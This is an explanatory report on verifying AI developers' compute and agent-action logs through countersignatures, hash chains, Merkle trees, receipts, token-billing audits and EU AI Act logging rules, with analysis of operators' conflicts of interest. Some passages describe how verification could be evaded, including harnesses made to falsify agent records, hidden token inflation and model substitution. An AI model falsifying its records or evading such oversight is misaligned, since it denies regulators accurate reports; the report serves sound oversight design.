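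Monfared and colleagues ran these tests alongside realistic workloads, including language-model inference, and found that delays could reveal meaningful patterns of use. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs, and don't claim that the tests would withstand every kind of cheating. Before accusing anyone based on these delays, a regulator would need to know how often an idle chip responds late because of heat, a slow network or a software fault. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1,000 chips in each test of a 100,000-chip fleet.

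The tests give evidence of whether a chip is busy, but they don't count its FLOPs. They might be most useful for checking the hours that a log records as idle. If a developer reports 5,000 chips as idle in June, a verifier could send those chips puzzles at random times that month. A chip that was secretly training a model should answer late, unless the developer paused the training or had a spare chip answer instead. The puzzles use power and chip time, so the verifier would probably test only a sample.

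### What a log should record

The countersigned unit should be the chip-hour, listed separately for each chip model. Operators already bill by it, both companies have records of it, and an electricity meter on each server can provide a rough check. Each entry also needs serial numbers and start and end times so that a verifier can find double counting and gaps.

The log should also include FLOP, as the developer's own estimate. The developer should record the parameters, tokens, number of bits and utilisation used in the estimate, and whether that utilisation includes recomputation. The operator shouldn't sign for any of these figures that it hasn't measured.

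A rule could reasonably require chip-hours to be accurate to about 1%, since customers would complain if their bills were much further out. It can't require the same of FLOP, because a believable error in utilisation changes the total by 25%. The EU's 30% margin therefore seems about right, and a tighter one would mostly encourage developers to report figures with false precision. Regulators should allow for the error when they set a limit. To prevent any run above 10^26 FLOP, they should start asking questions at a declared total of about 7.7 × 10^25, since the true total could be 30% higher.

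The limit on undeclared work should be a number of chip-hours rather than a percentage, because about 5.6 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation is enough for 10^25 FLOP, whoever owns the chips. To stay below that, a company with 100,000 chips would have to account for all but 0.6% of its chip-hours in a year, which may be possible with good records. A company with a million chips would have to account for all but 0.06%, and ordinary breakdowns could easily exceed that, so the verifier would need to examine the larger gaps individually.

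A legislature could avoid much of the conversion problem by setting limits in chip-hours or capacity, as the November export rule does with total processing performance. A limit of 56 million H100-hours per training run would correspond to 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Developers with inefficient software would get less computation from the same allowance. The limit would also become looser as software improved, so it would need regular revision.

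## What do signatures and countersignatures on a log prove?

A signature on a log entry proves that someone holding a particular key signed that exact text, but not that the text is true. With a few additions, signatures can also prove that nobody has altered or removed entries since they were signed, and a verifier can check this with little computation even in a very long log.

### A log of three entries

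A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who keeps a file's hash can therefore tell later whether the file has changed.

A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private key that the developer keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The developer's software computes the signature from the private key and the entry's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the entry. If somebody later changes the entry from 4,096 chips to 2,048, the check fails. The developer can't plausibly deny having signed the entry unless somebody might have stolen its private key.

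Someone can delete an entry from a log even if each entry is signed separately. A hash chain makes the deletion detectable because each entry includes the hash of the previous one. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Job | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, 4,096 chips, 2–16 November | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Training, 4,096 chips, 16–30 November | 7c1e | 04b9 |
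| 3 | Inference, 1,000 chips, December | 04b9 | e52a |

Suppose the developer deletes entry 2 in January. Entry 3 still contains 04b9, but the entry before it now has the hash 7c1e, so the chain breaks. The developer can repair it by putting 7c1e into entry 3 and signing again. The hash of entry 3 becomes, say, 91d0, and the two-entry log looks intact. Only someone who kept entry 3's old hash, e52a, can tell that the log has changed, so the operator should sign the latest hash every evening and keep a copy. That signature covers every entry up to that point.

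Now suppose the developer never wrote entry 2. The log has the same two entries and also ends in 91d0, but nobody has a copy of e52a because that hash never existed. The chain is intact and every signature is valid, so only evidence from outside the log, such as the operator's own schedule, could reveal the missing job.

### Checking one entry in a million

To check a long chain, a verifier has to recompute every hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. If their hashes are *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* and *j*, the tree is

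*g = hash(a, b), h = hash(c, d), i = hash(e, f)*

*k = hash(g, h), l = hash(i, j)*

*root = hash(k, l)*

To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the log's keeper supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes *c*, *g* and *l*. The verifier hashes the entry itself to get *d*, combines it with *c* to get *h*, combines *g* and *h* to get *k*, and combines *k* and *l* to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

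A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When the example log had four entries, its root was *k*. A verifier who kept *k* needs only *l* to compute the new root. If somebody had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, *k* and *l* would not produce the new root. A proof that starts from three entries instead of four takes four hashes. A proof for a log of a million entries takes at most 21.

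Inclusion proofs would suit an operator with many customers, because the operator could prove to a verifier that one developer's job is in the log without showing anyone else's. A rival who sees the hash of a neighbouring entry could still guess the customer, chips and dates, hash each guess and look for a match. Adding a random number to every entry before hashing it prevents this.

### Different logs for different readers

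An operator could keep two versions of its log, showing the verifier a tree that omits a certain training job and the developer a tree that includes it. Both trees would have valid signatures, and each reader's proofs would work. This is called a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade their audits this way, so users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

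Readers can expose a split view by comparing signed roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries prove that something is wrong, and the operator can't disown its signatures. But this works only if the readers know about each other and compare their roots.

Outside witnesses make the comparison each time the log grows. The operator sends every witness a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size and root, along with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that witness signed. The witness signs the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed a tree containing the training job will therefore refuse to sign one that omits it. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, lets readers require a quorum, or minimum number of witness signatures, before they trust a proof.

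If there are *n* witnesses and each reader requires *q* signatures, then to show two readers different logs the operator needs some witnesses to sign both:

*witnesses who must sign both versions ≥ 2q − n*

With five witnesses and a quorum of three, the operator could show readers two conflicting versions of the log only if at least one witness cheated by signing both. With a quorum of four, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but the log would stall whenever two were offline. These numbers assume that all readers rely on the same five witnesses. If the verifier and the developer rely on completely different witnesses, the operator can show each of them a different version without any witness cheating.

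Witnesses don't need to read a log's entries. Their signatures help ensure that everyone sees the same log, but entries in it may still be false. A log that only one regulator reads may hardly need witnesses, since the regulator can keep the checkpoints itself. Witnesses would be more useful under a treaty, where inspectors from several countries might otherwise see different logs.

### The web's certificate logs

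Certificate Transparency has used public Merkle-tree logs on a very large scale for years. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that links the bank's web address to its public key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs it. Browsers trust many authorities, and a careless or compromised one can issue a certificate that the site's owner never requested. In 2011 somebody hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. That attack led to Certificate Transparency, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a report by the internet company Cloudflare on a later incident.

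The authority submits a certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers reject certificates without enough timestamps. Site owners, or companies acting for them, search the logs for certificates they never requested. If a log has 24 hours to add a certificate, a bad one can be in use for up to 48 hours before anyone can find it there.

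Chrome requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. At least two different operators must run those logs. Hardenize's *certificate transparency sct auditing* explains that an authority and two log operators could in theory collude to produce timestamps for a certificate that never became public. Chrome used to guard against this by requiring that one of the logs be Google's, which gave Google a copy of everything. In *Chrome CT Policy Update*, O'Brien (2022) announced that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 would instead need timestamps from logs run by two distinct operators, so Chrome now relies on those operators not colluding.

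The incident Cloudflare described shows how much public logs depend on people checking them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The certificates were in the public logs, but outsiders took more than 18 months to point them out. Cloudflare runs both a log and a service that alerts customers to such certificates. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its own names because there were too many to review. Its staff also misjudged the first two reports from outside.

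Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require timestamps, so Fina could have used the certificates without logging them. DigiCert's *logging public tls ssl certificates in to public ct logs* explains that Chrome now requires authorities to log every website certificate, and that DigiCert, a large American authority, ended its logging opt-out on 1 June 2026, even for test certificates.

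The browser check would be the hardest part of this system to copy for AI. If browsers reject unlogged certificates, those certificates are of little use to an attacker, so authorities have a strong reason to log what they issue. Chips, by contrast, will train a model whether or not anyone logs the job. A regulator could create a similar checkpoint by refusing to approve a model for release until the developer produced receipts for all its training. But the developer could withhold some of the receipts, so the regulator would need its own estimate of how much compute the training took. The checkpoint also wouldn't cover models that a company used only internally.

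### How certificate logs have failed

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, a log signed a timestamp for a certificate but never added the certificate. In four, it signed inconsistent versions of its state, which is what a split view looks like from outside. Most of the failures came from flaws in how the logs added or stored entries. One came from a security breach and two from cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in memory. Ayer doesn't list deliberate deception as a cause. Two conflicting roots therefore prove that a log is unreliable, but not that its operator meant to deceive anyone.

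Heavy use and hardware faults can also damage a log. In March 2025 an overloaded database apparently lost entries from DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log, and Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, recommended retiring it. In 2021 a single flipped bit made another log, Yeti 2022, unusable. Its operator could not repair it, because that would have meant finding data to match the wrong hash. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) notes that this did not affect web users. When DigiCert (2020) retired an older log, it explained that certificate authorities must submit each certificate to several logs, so the system can survive losing one. Deployment records would also need to go to several logs, since otherwise one hardware fault could leave the verifier with a record that nobody could authenticate.

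A log can also be incomplete because some entries were never written. In April 2026, a certificate authority called Certainly issued 5,868 certificates during a stress test without recording some or all of the required entries in its internal audit log. The logging system could not keep up with about 300 certificates a second, according to djeffery's incident report to Mozilla, *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing*. Certainly discovered the missing entries during its annual audit. A busy datacentre could lose entries in the same way, and an accidental gap would look the same to a verifier as a deliberate one.

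### Receipts for any signed statement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea beyond certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a list of a program's components. A transparency service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The examples come from software, but according to the paper, the design would also work for other supply chains, including hardware.

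A SCITT receipt contains an inclusion proof, so a service must add a statement to its tree before it can issue the receipt. This avoids the failure behind those six broken promises, because a certificate log's timestamp is normally only a promise to add the certificate later.

The architecture and the receipt format both became Proposed Standards in June 2026. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipt format. A companion document on how software should communicate with a transparency service was still awaiting publication in August, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page. That page also lists dozens of related documents, including an early draft on receipts for AI agents' sessions. A draft by Mih (2026), which is an individual proposal and not a standard, describes something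 closer to a deployment log. In it, an operator keeps its own log, and outside witnesses check the log's checkpoints and keep or countersign them.

SCITT is built around statements with a single issuer. For a deployment log, the developer and the operator could each sign their own statement about a job and file it under the same job number. The verifier would then compare the two. This resembles export paperwork, in which each party mostly answers for its own document, and the operator wouldn't have to sign claims it can't check.

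Birkholz and colleagues state that issuers can make false statements, and can register some statements while withholding others. Registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. Issuers may also encrypt their statements, so the service may be unable to read what it registers. If an operator ran such a service and did nothing more, its receipt would be the weakest kind of countersignature.

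### Three things a countersigner may mean

Schaad's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, the internet standard for countersignatures, defines a countersignature as a second signature that confirms the first. The usual example is a notary, who witnesses that a person signed a document. By default, a countersignature means only that the first signature exists. People are likely to assume that an operator's signature on a log means much more, so the log should specify which of three meanings applies.

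| What the operator means | What it checks first | False claim it could catch | Carrier's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I received this record" | The developer's signature | None about the job | A receipt for a sealed box |
| "It matches my own record" | Its scheduling and billing data | 2,048 chips declared when the developer rented 4,096 | Checking the number of boxes against its own loading list |
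| "I measured this myself" | Readings it took during the job | Two weeks of training declared when the chips sat idle | Weighing or opening the box |

A carrier that accepts a sealed box can honestly sign for one box, even if the label says servers and the box contains bricks. Carriers often protect themselves by writing "said to contain" before the shipper's description. An operator that signs for receipt is in the same position. Its signature, if dated, is evidence that the developer made the claim by that day, but not that the claim is true. The date prevents the developer from inventing a different account after the regulator starts asking questions.

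This follows from how a verifier should weigh a signature:

*odds that the entry is true, after the signature = odds before × (chance of signing a true entry ÷ chance of signing a false one)*

If an operator signs every entry it receives, its signature is no evidence that an entry is true, because it would have signed a false one too. Suppose instead that the operator checks entries against its own schedule, and signs 99% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. A true entry is then about 20 times as likely to be signed as a false one. If one entry in ten was false to begin with, only about one in 180 of the signed entries will be false. Measurement can have the same effect, provided that the readings would usually be different if an entry were false.

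A match provides this much evidence only if the operator's record comes from a source other than the customer, as its scheduling data does. If the operator knows a job's declared purpose only from the customer's order form, checking that field just compares the customer's claim with itself.

Measurements have limits too. The sample job of 4,096 chips over two weeks would use about 960 megawatt-hours at 700 watts per chip. An operator that measured only 100 megawatt-hours could refuse to confirm that the chips had been busy. A reading of 960 megawatt-hours would support the claim that they were busy, but training a different model could have used the same amount of electricity, just as a box of bricks can weigh as much as a box of servers. When the operator vouches for its own measurements, the verifier still has to trust the operator, unless the chips can sign measurements of their own.

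Encryption further weakens a receipt. Schaad warns that a countersignature on encrypted data covers only the encrypted version. Someone can construct encrypted data that decrypts to two different, apparently valid texts under two different keys, and a countersignature can't reveal this. A developer could then show a small job to a regulator and a large one to an investor, with the same operator's signature on both. To prevent this, the developer should sign the readable entry before encrypting it.

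In a good log, the operator would mark each field as received, matched or measured, much as companies do with the codes on Form 741 for uranium shipments. In the sample entry, the operator could mark the chips and times as matched, any energy reading as measured, and the declared purpose as received. The full version of Schaad's countersignature can include these marks because it lets the countersigner add and sign its own fields. The abbreviated version contains only the signature, so the verifier would have to guess which mark applies to each field.

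## How can an AI system's actions be counted, and who can countersign them?

Actions are harder to count than chip-hours because they have no agreed unit. Suppose a developer's legal department asks the company's own AI agent to review six supplier contracts and email its findings to two outside lawyers. The agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes messages to the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. The table shows three ways to count this task.

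| Step | Model calls | Tool calls | Changes in outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files in a folder | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open six contracts, all requested in one reply | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Start a sub-agent, which looks up two companies in a public register and reports back | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Send two emails, one of which fails | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Send the failed email again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tell the user that the work is done | 1 | 0 | 0 |
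| Total | 9 | 12 | 2 |

The developer could honestly report 9, 12 or 2 actions, or 13 if starting the sub-agent is itself a tool call. A company under a cap would presumably choose the definition that gives 2.

Counting only changes would miss some serious actions, such as an agent copying a hospital's patient records. A better rule might count every request to an outside service and note whether it read or changed something. That gives four requests here, or five if the failed email reached the lawyer's mail server.

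A count of tokens or FLOP cannot replace a count of actions. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a model generated 2,624 reasoning tokens before its answer. On a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, generating them would take about 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP, whether or not any action followed. A tool call that deletes a database might need only 40 tokens, or 4 × 10^12 FLOP, and one that emails 10,000 people could be just as short. A developer could publish an average number of tokens per action, but the average would change with each new model and with what customers asked for.

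### Who else has a record

An outside service that receives a request is the natural party to countersign it. Like the consignee of an exported shipment, it can confirm what arrived without relying on the sender's records. In the example, the lawyers' mail servers logged two messages, and the public register probably logged two lookups.

When one company runs the agent and another runs the model, the company running the model is the natural countersigner for a model call. Here the developer runs both, so no outsider has a record of the nine model calls. The seven tool calls that listed and opened files took place in the developer's own storage, where the developer controls any log, so outsiders have records of at most five of the 12 tool calls. When AI developers use agents on their own code and research, nearly all the actions may be internal, although a regulator might care most about those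 actions.

The developer's own record may not be reliable either. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. The researchers also made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or adding a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid every time, because the record was already false when the harness sealed it.

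Records can also lose entries without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving invalid tool calls, affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. The harness never carried out the rejected calls, so the record undercounts actions only if attempts count as actions.

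Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the harness, recording its messages to and from the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They checked each log against the other. In one test, this exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, an AI model that had only the harness's record caught 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered records. The tasks were all short programming jobs, so the method may do less well on longer and more varied work.

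In a commercial deployment, the developer would probably run the second log too, which brings back the original problem. A copy held by another company would help. For 84 of the runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched their own log exactly.

### Receipts from the receiving service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for each action. The agent presents an authorisation token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service records the type of action, the time, hashes of the input and output, and whether it carried out the request, refused it or hit an error. It encrypts these details so that only the owner can read them, signs the receipt and publishes it in a public log. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond in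 Figuera's tests, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

By contrast, in the design from *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software produces one receipt per tool call. These receipts can expose a model that reports five search results when the tool returned three. They are much weaker evidence against a developer that controls the software and wants to hide something.

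Sello has a different weakness for a verifier. If the developer owns the agent, only the developer can decrypt the receipts, and it can choose which ones to disclose. But each receipt has a public part, which identifies the service and contains a hash of the agent's token. A verifier with the hashes of all the developer's tokens could count the receipts without reading them, but it would still need to know that the developer had not left any out.

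Figuera acknowledges several other gaps. An action that involves no outside service leaves no receipt, a service could collude with whoever runs the agent, and a log's operator could return only ten of 20 receipts. No service had adopted the system when Figuera described it in May 2026, and services have little reason to adopt it voluntarily. A regulator that wanted receipts would probably have to require them, perhaps starting with banks and large email providers.

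### Why two honest counts can differ

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao classes the fourth email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender. Giving every agent its own account would easily rule out the last explanation.

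Retries cause similar confusion. If a mail server delivers a message but its confirmation gets lost, the harness may record a failure and send the message again. The developer then counts one successful email, while the server counts two. Sello's duplicate rule treats receipts as one event if they share the same service, token, action, input, output and time to the nearest second. That removes some repeats, but it would also merge two genuine, identical orders placed in the same second.

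A single tool call can also update 500 customer records, and the service might log this as one request or as 500 changes. If a sub-agent and its parent both log the same lookup, adding their logs counts it twice, just as adding two operators' answers counted the sublet chips twice.

A log with one duplicate and one missing action still has the right total, so a verifier should match individual entries. Matching is much easier if the agent sends an identifier with every request and the service records it. The verifier also has to check in both directions, because a log entry with no matching service record may be false, and a service record with no matching log entry may indicate an omission.

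Even then, disproving a claim is easier than confirming it. One unlogged action that was certainly the agent's disproves the claim that the developer logs every external action. Confirming the claim requires independent evidence that would reveal any unlogged action. Zhao proves that the developer's own log can't provide this, because it could look the same whether or not such an action took place.

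### A signed receipt for one model call

Two Internet-Drafts from summer 2026 propose receipts for individual requests to a model. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and neither of these is a standard. Both will expire in early 2027 unless renewed.

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a receipt from an issuer, the system that decides whether to pass a request on to a model provider. The issuer signs every field in the sample below.

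| Field | Sample value | What the signature leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | trace-tv-001 | That there were no other calls |
| Request hash | 8f3a7e2b… (64 characters in full) | That the issuer really received this request |
| Model | gpt-4o | That this model ran |
| Outcome | ALLOWED | That the model answered |
| Policy applied | budget_guard | That the policy was suitable |
| Time | 23 April 2026, 10:15:30 UTC | That the issuer signed at that time |

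The issuer also produces receipts for requests it blocks, so the number of receipts can exceed the number of model calls. Chueayen notes that finding omitted decisions requires comparing the receipts with a record that the issuer does not produce.

In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), the signer is instead the software that runs the model inside secure hardware. The receipt includes hashes of the model's files, the request and the response. It also refers to an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software is running. A verifier who checks the attestation has evidence of which software signed the receipt, and anyone who has the request and response can recompute their hashes.

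The time, running time and memory use on a receipt are only what the software reports. Receipts also carry sequence numbers, which can expose some missing receipts, as on Form 741, but the numbering restarts whenever the software does. The attestation doesn't show when a particular request ran, because the hardware usually produces it when the software starts. It also covers only the main processor, not the AI chip.

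AIR receipts have no field for tokens, and Tsyrulnikov mentions a log of tool calls only as a possibility for a future version. A complete set of receipts would therefore show how many model calls were made, but not how many actions followed.

### Usage that customers can't see

The closest existing case is billing for AI services. Many providers charge for all of a model's reasoning tokens but show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so customers have to rely on the provider's count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for padding this count and "call inflation" for the equivalent problem in agent services.

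Researchers have tried several ways to audit hidden tokens. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to its hidden reasoning in a hash tree. A trusted auditor uses the tree to check the number of tokens, then tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. In its developers' experiments, the method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Predictive Auditing* uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been. A third approach looks for statistical inconsistencies in the reported counts. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could pass all three kinds of audit with inflated counts, because each relies on evidence the provider supplies or influences.

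*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a test that uses only a service's answers to look for signs that the provider is making its model's output longer. If it is, a further push toward longer answers has less effect. Seven of 15 real services behaved in a way consistent with inflation, which is a worrying share but doesn't prove that any of them cheated. A provider that pads its answers does generate the extra tokens, so its count may be accurate even if the bill is unfair.

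A provider can also report the right number of tokens but use a cheaper model, such as a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that benchmark scores barely distinguish quantised models from the originals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for models that anyone can download. The auditor ranks each of the service's answers among answers from a trusted copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. An audit with unusual questions might fail, because the provider could recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

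Occasional substitution takes more queries to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a formula equivalent to

*queries needed = ln(1 ÷ acceptable chance of missing it) ÷ (share of requests diverted × chance that a diverted answer is recognisable)*

An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution needs about 150 queries if the provider diverts 10% of requests and a fifth of the diverted answers are recognisable. If the provider diverts 1%, the auditor needs about 1,500. For quantised models, the chance of recognising an answer depends on the model and the questions.

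A regulator counting actions would be in a weaker position than these customers, who can at least test the answers they receive. The token audits are also designed to detect overstated use, but a developer under a cap would want to understate it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of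 each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 of the AI Act sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. If an AI inspector took about seven months, as the Commerce officer did in the Supermicro case, the company could already have lawfully deleted its logs.

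*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Article 12 doesn't require a countersignature, a total of actions or compute, or a matching record from an outside service. Many general-purpose agents will also fall outside the high-risk rules, because their status depends on what people use them for.

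### Privacy and hashes

An action log can reveal far more about people than a record of chip-hours can, including whom a user emailed, what they searched for and which clinic they booked. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) recommends access controls, data minimisation and limits on how long companies keep such logs.

The log could store only a hash of each request and response. The verifier can still count entries, and can later choose some at random, ask the developer for the originals and check them against the hashes. The developer must keep the originals long enough to supply them, so the personal data still exists, but the verifier sees only a sample.

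Short or predictable requests, such as "HIV clinic near me", can be guessed from their hashes as easily as the log entries of an operator's other customers. Chueayen therefore says companies must treat request hashes as potentially personal data. Hashing with a secret key prevents such guesses, but outsiders then can't check the hash without the key. Even if the contents are encrypted, a public Sello receipt still shows which service an agent used, and repeated visits to an addiction clinic's booking system could reveal sensitive information.

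A log for counting actions needs only an identifier, the time, the receiving service, the type of action and a hash of the contents. The type should stay readable to the verifier, who can't tell a search from a bank transfer by the hash alone. These entries still show which services an agent used, so the verifier's copy should be confidential, and a public version should give only totals.

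## What changes when the operator gains from a false record?

An operator's signature is useful evidence only if the operator would refuse to sign a false entry. It is doubtful that the companies running chips for some of the largest AI developers would refuse, because they also own shares in those developers, lend them money and resell their models. This makes them interested parties, meaning that they gain or lose depending on what the record shows.

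### Shares, loans and rent

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its filings describe its ties to its suppliers in unusual detail. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price. Amazon also has convertible notes, loans it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

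Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of these non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". The shares have the same rights as ordinary ones except on voting and conversion, so Amazon can't use them to direct Anthropic's management, but it gains as much per share as any other investor when the price rises.

Amazon and Google also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. Both companies take a fee when customers buy Claude models through their clouds, and both sell competing models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

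Microsoft has a smaller version of the same arrangement. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts Anthropic's minimum spending with Microsoft at $44.9 billion and its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom at $161.2 billion. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Other chipmakers own shares in Anthropic. Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion to a $26 billion share purchase alongside the listing, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an affiliate of the chip manufacturer TSMC also took part, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

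Microsoft's largest tie of this kind is to OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that it held roughly 27% of the company, though later share sales have probably reduced that. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue, and was still owed $6 billion at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received another $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

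An operator can also depend on a developer without owning much of it. *Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
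| Akamai | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | About 2,300% |

Amazon could lose Anthropic as a tenant without much harm to its sales, so its shares in Anthropic are the larger influence on it. Nscale, a young datacentre company, could hardly survive losing a contract worth 23 times its revenue. A rule that disqualified only shareholders might treat Nscale as a neutral signer.

Developers that run their own chips, as Google and Meta largely do, have no second signer. Two departments of Google could sign the same log, but they answer to the same chief executive. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, develops models and has also agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity. It could countersign for Anthropic's jobs, but would have nobody to countersign for its own at the same site.

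### Which way each signer wants the count to go

A customer and a supplier check each other's figures when one company's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a developer uses 60 million chip-hours from an operator at $2 each, for a bill of $120 million. If the operator overstates the hours by 10%, it gains $12 million at the developer's expense, so the developer's accountants have reason to object.

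Now suppose the law caps the developer at 56 million chip-hours. If the operator enforces the cap, it loses $8 million in sales. Both companies do better if the developer uses 60 million hours and the log shows 56 million.

| What the count decides | Developer prefers | Operator prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A bill for metered use | A low count | A high count |
| A bill below a prepaid minimum | No preference | No preference |
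| Compliance with a ceiling | A low count | Usually a low count |
| Compliance with a floor | A high count | Usually a high count |

If a developer exaggerated its compute use to claim it had met a minimum, the operator could expose this by refusing to sign the log. But an operator that owns part of the developer has little reason to do so. Microsoft, for example, was an investor in OpenAI and had nothing obvious to gain from telling the public that the Superalignment team was short of compute.

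The invoice may be better evidence than the log, since the two companies had opposite interests when they agreed on it. In the example, an invoice for 60 million hours would expose a log that shows 56 million, so a verifier should ask for both. The companies could still hide the difference by charging $2.14 an hour for 56 million hours, which comes to the same $120 million. The verifier would have to know the contract price to notice this. Anthropic blacked out chip prices in the contracts it filed, which securities law allows, so a regulator would need its own power to see them.

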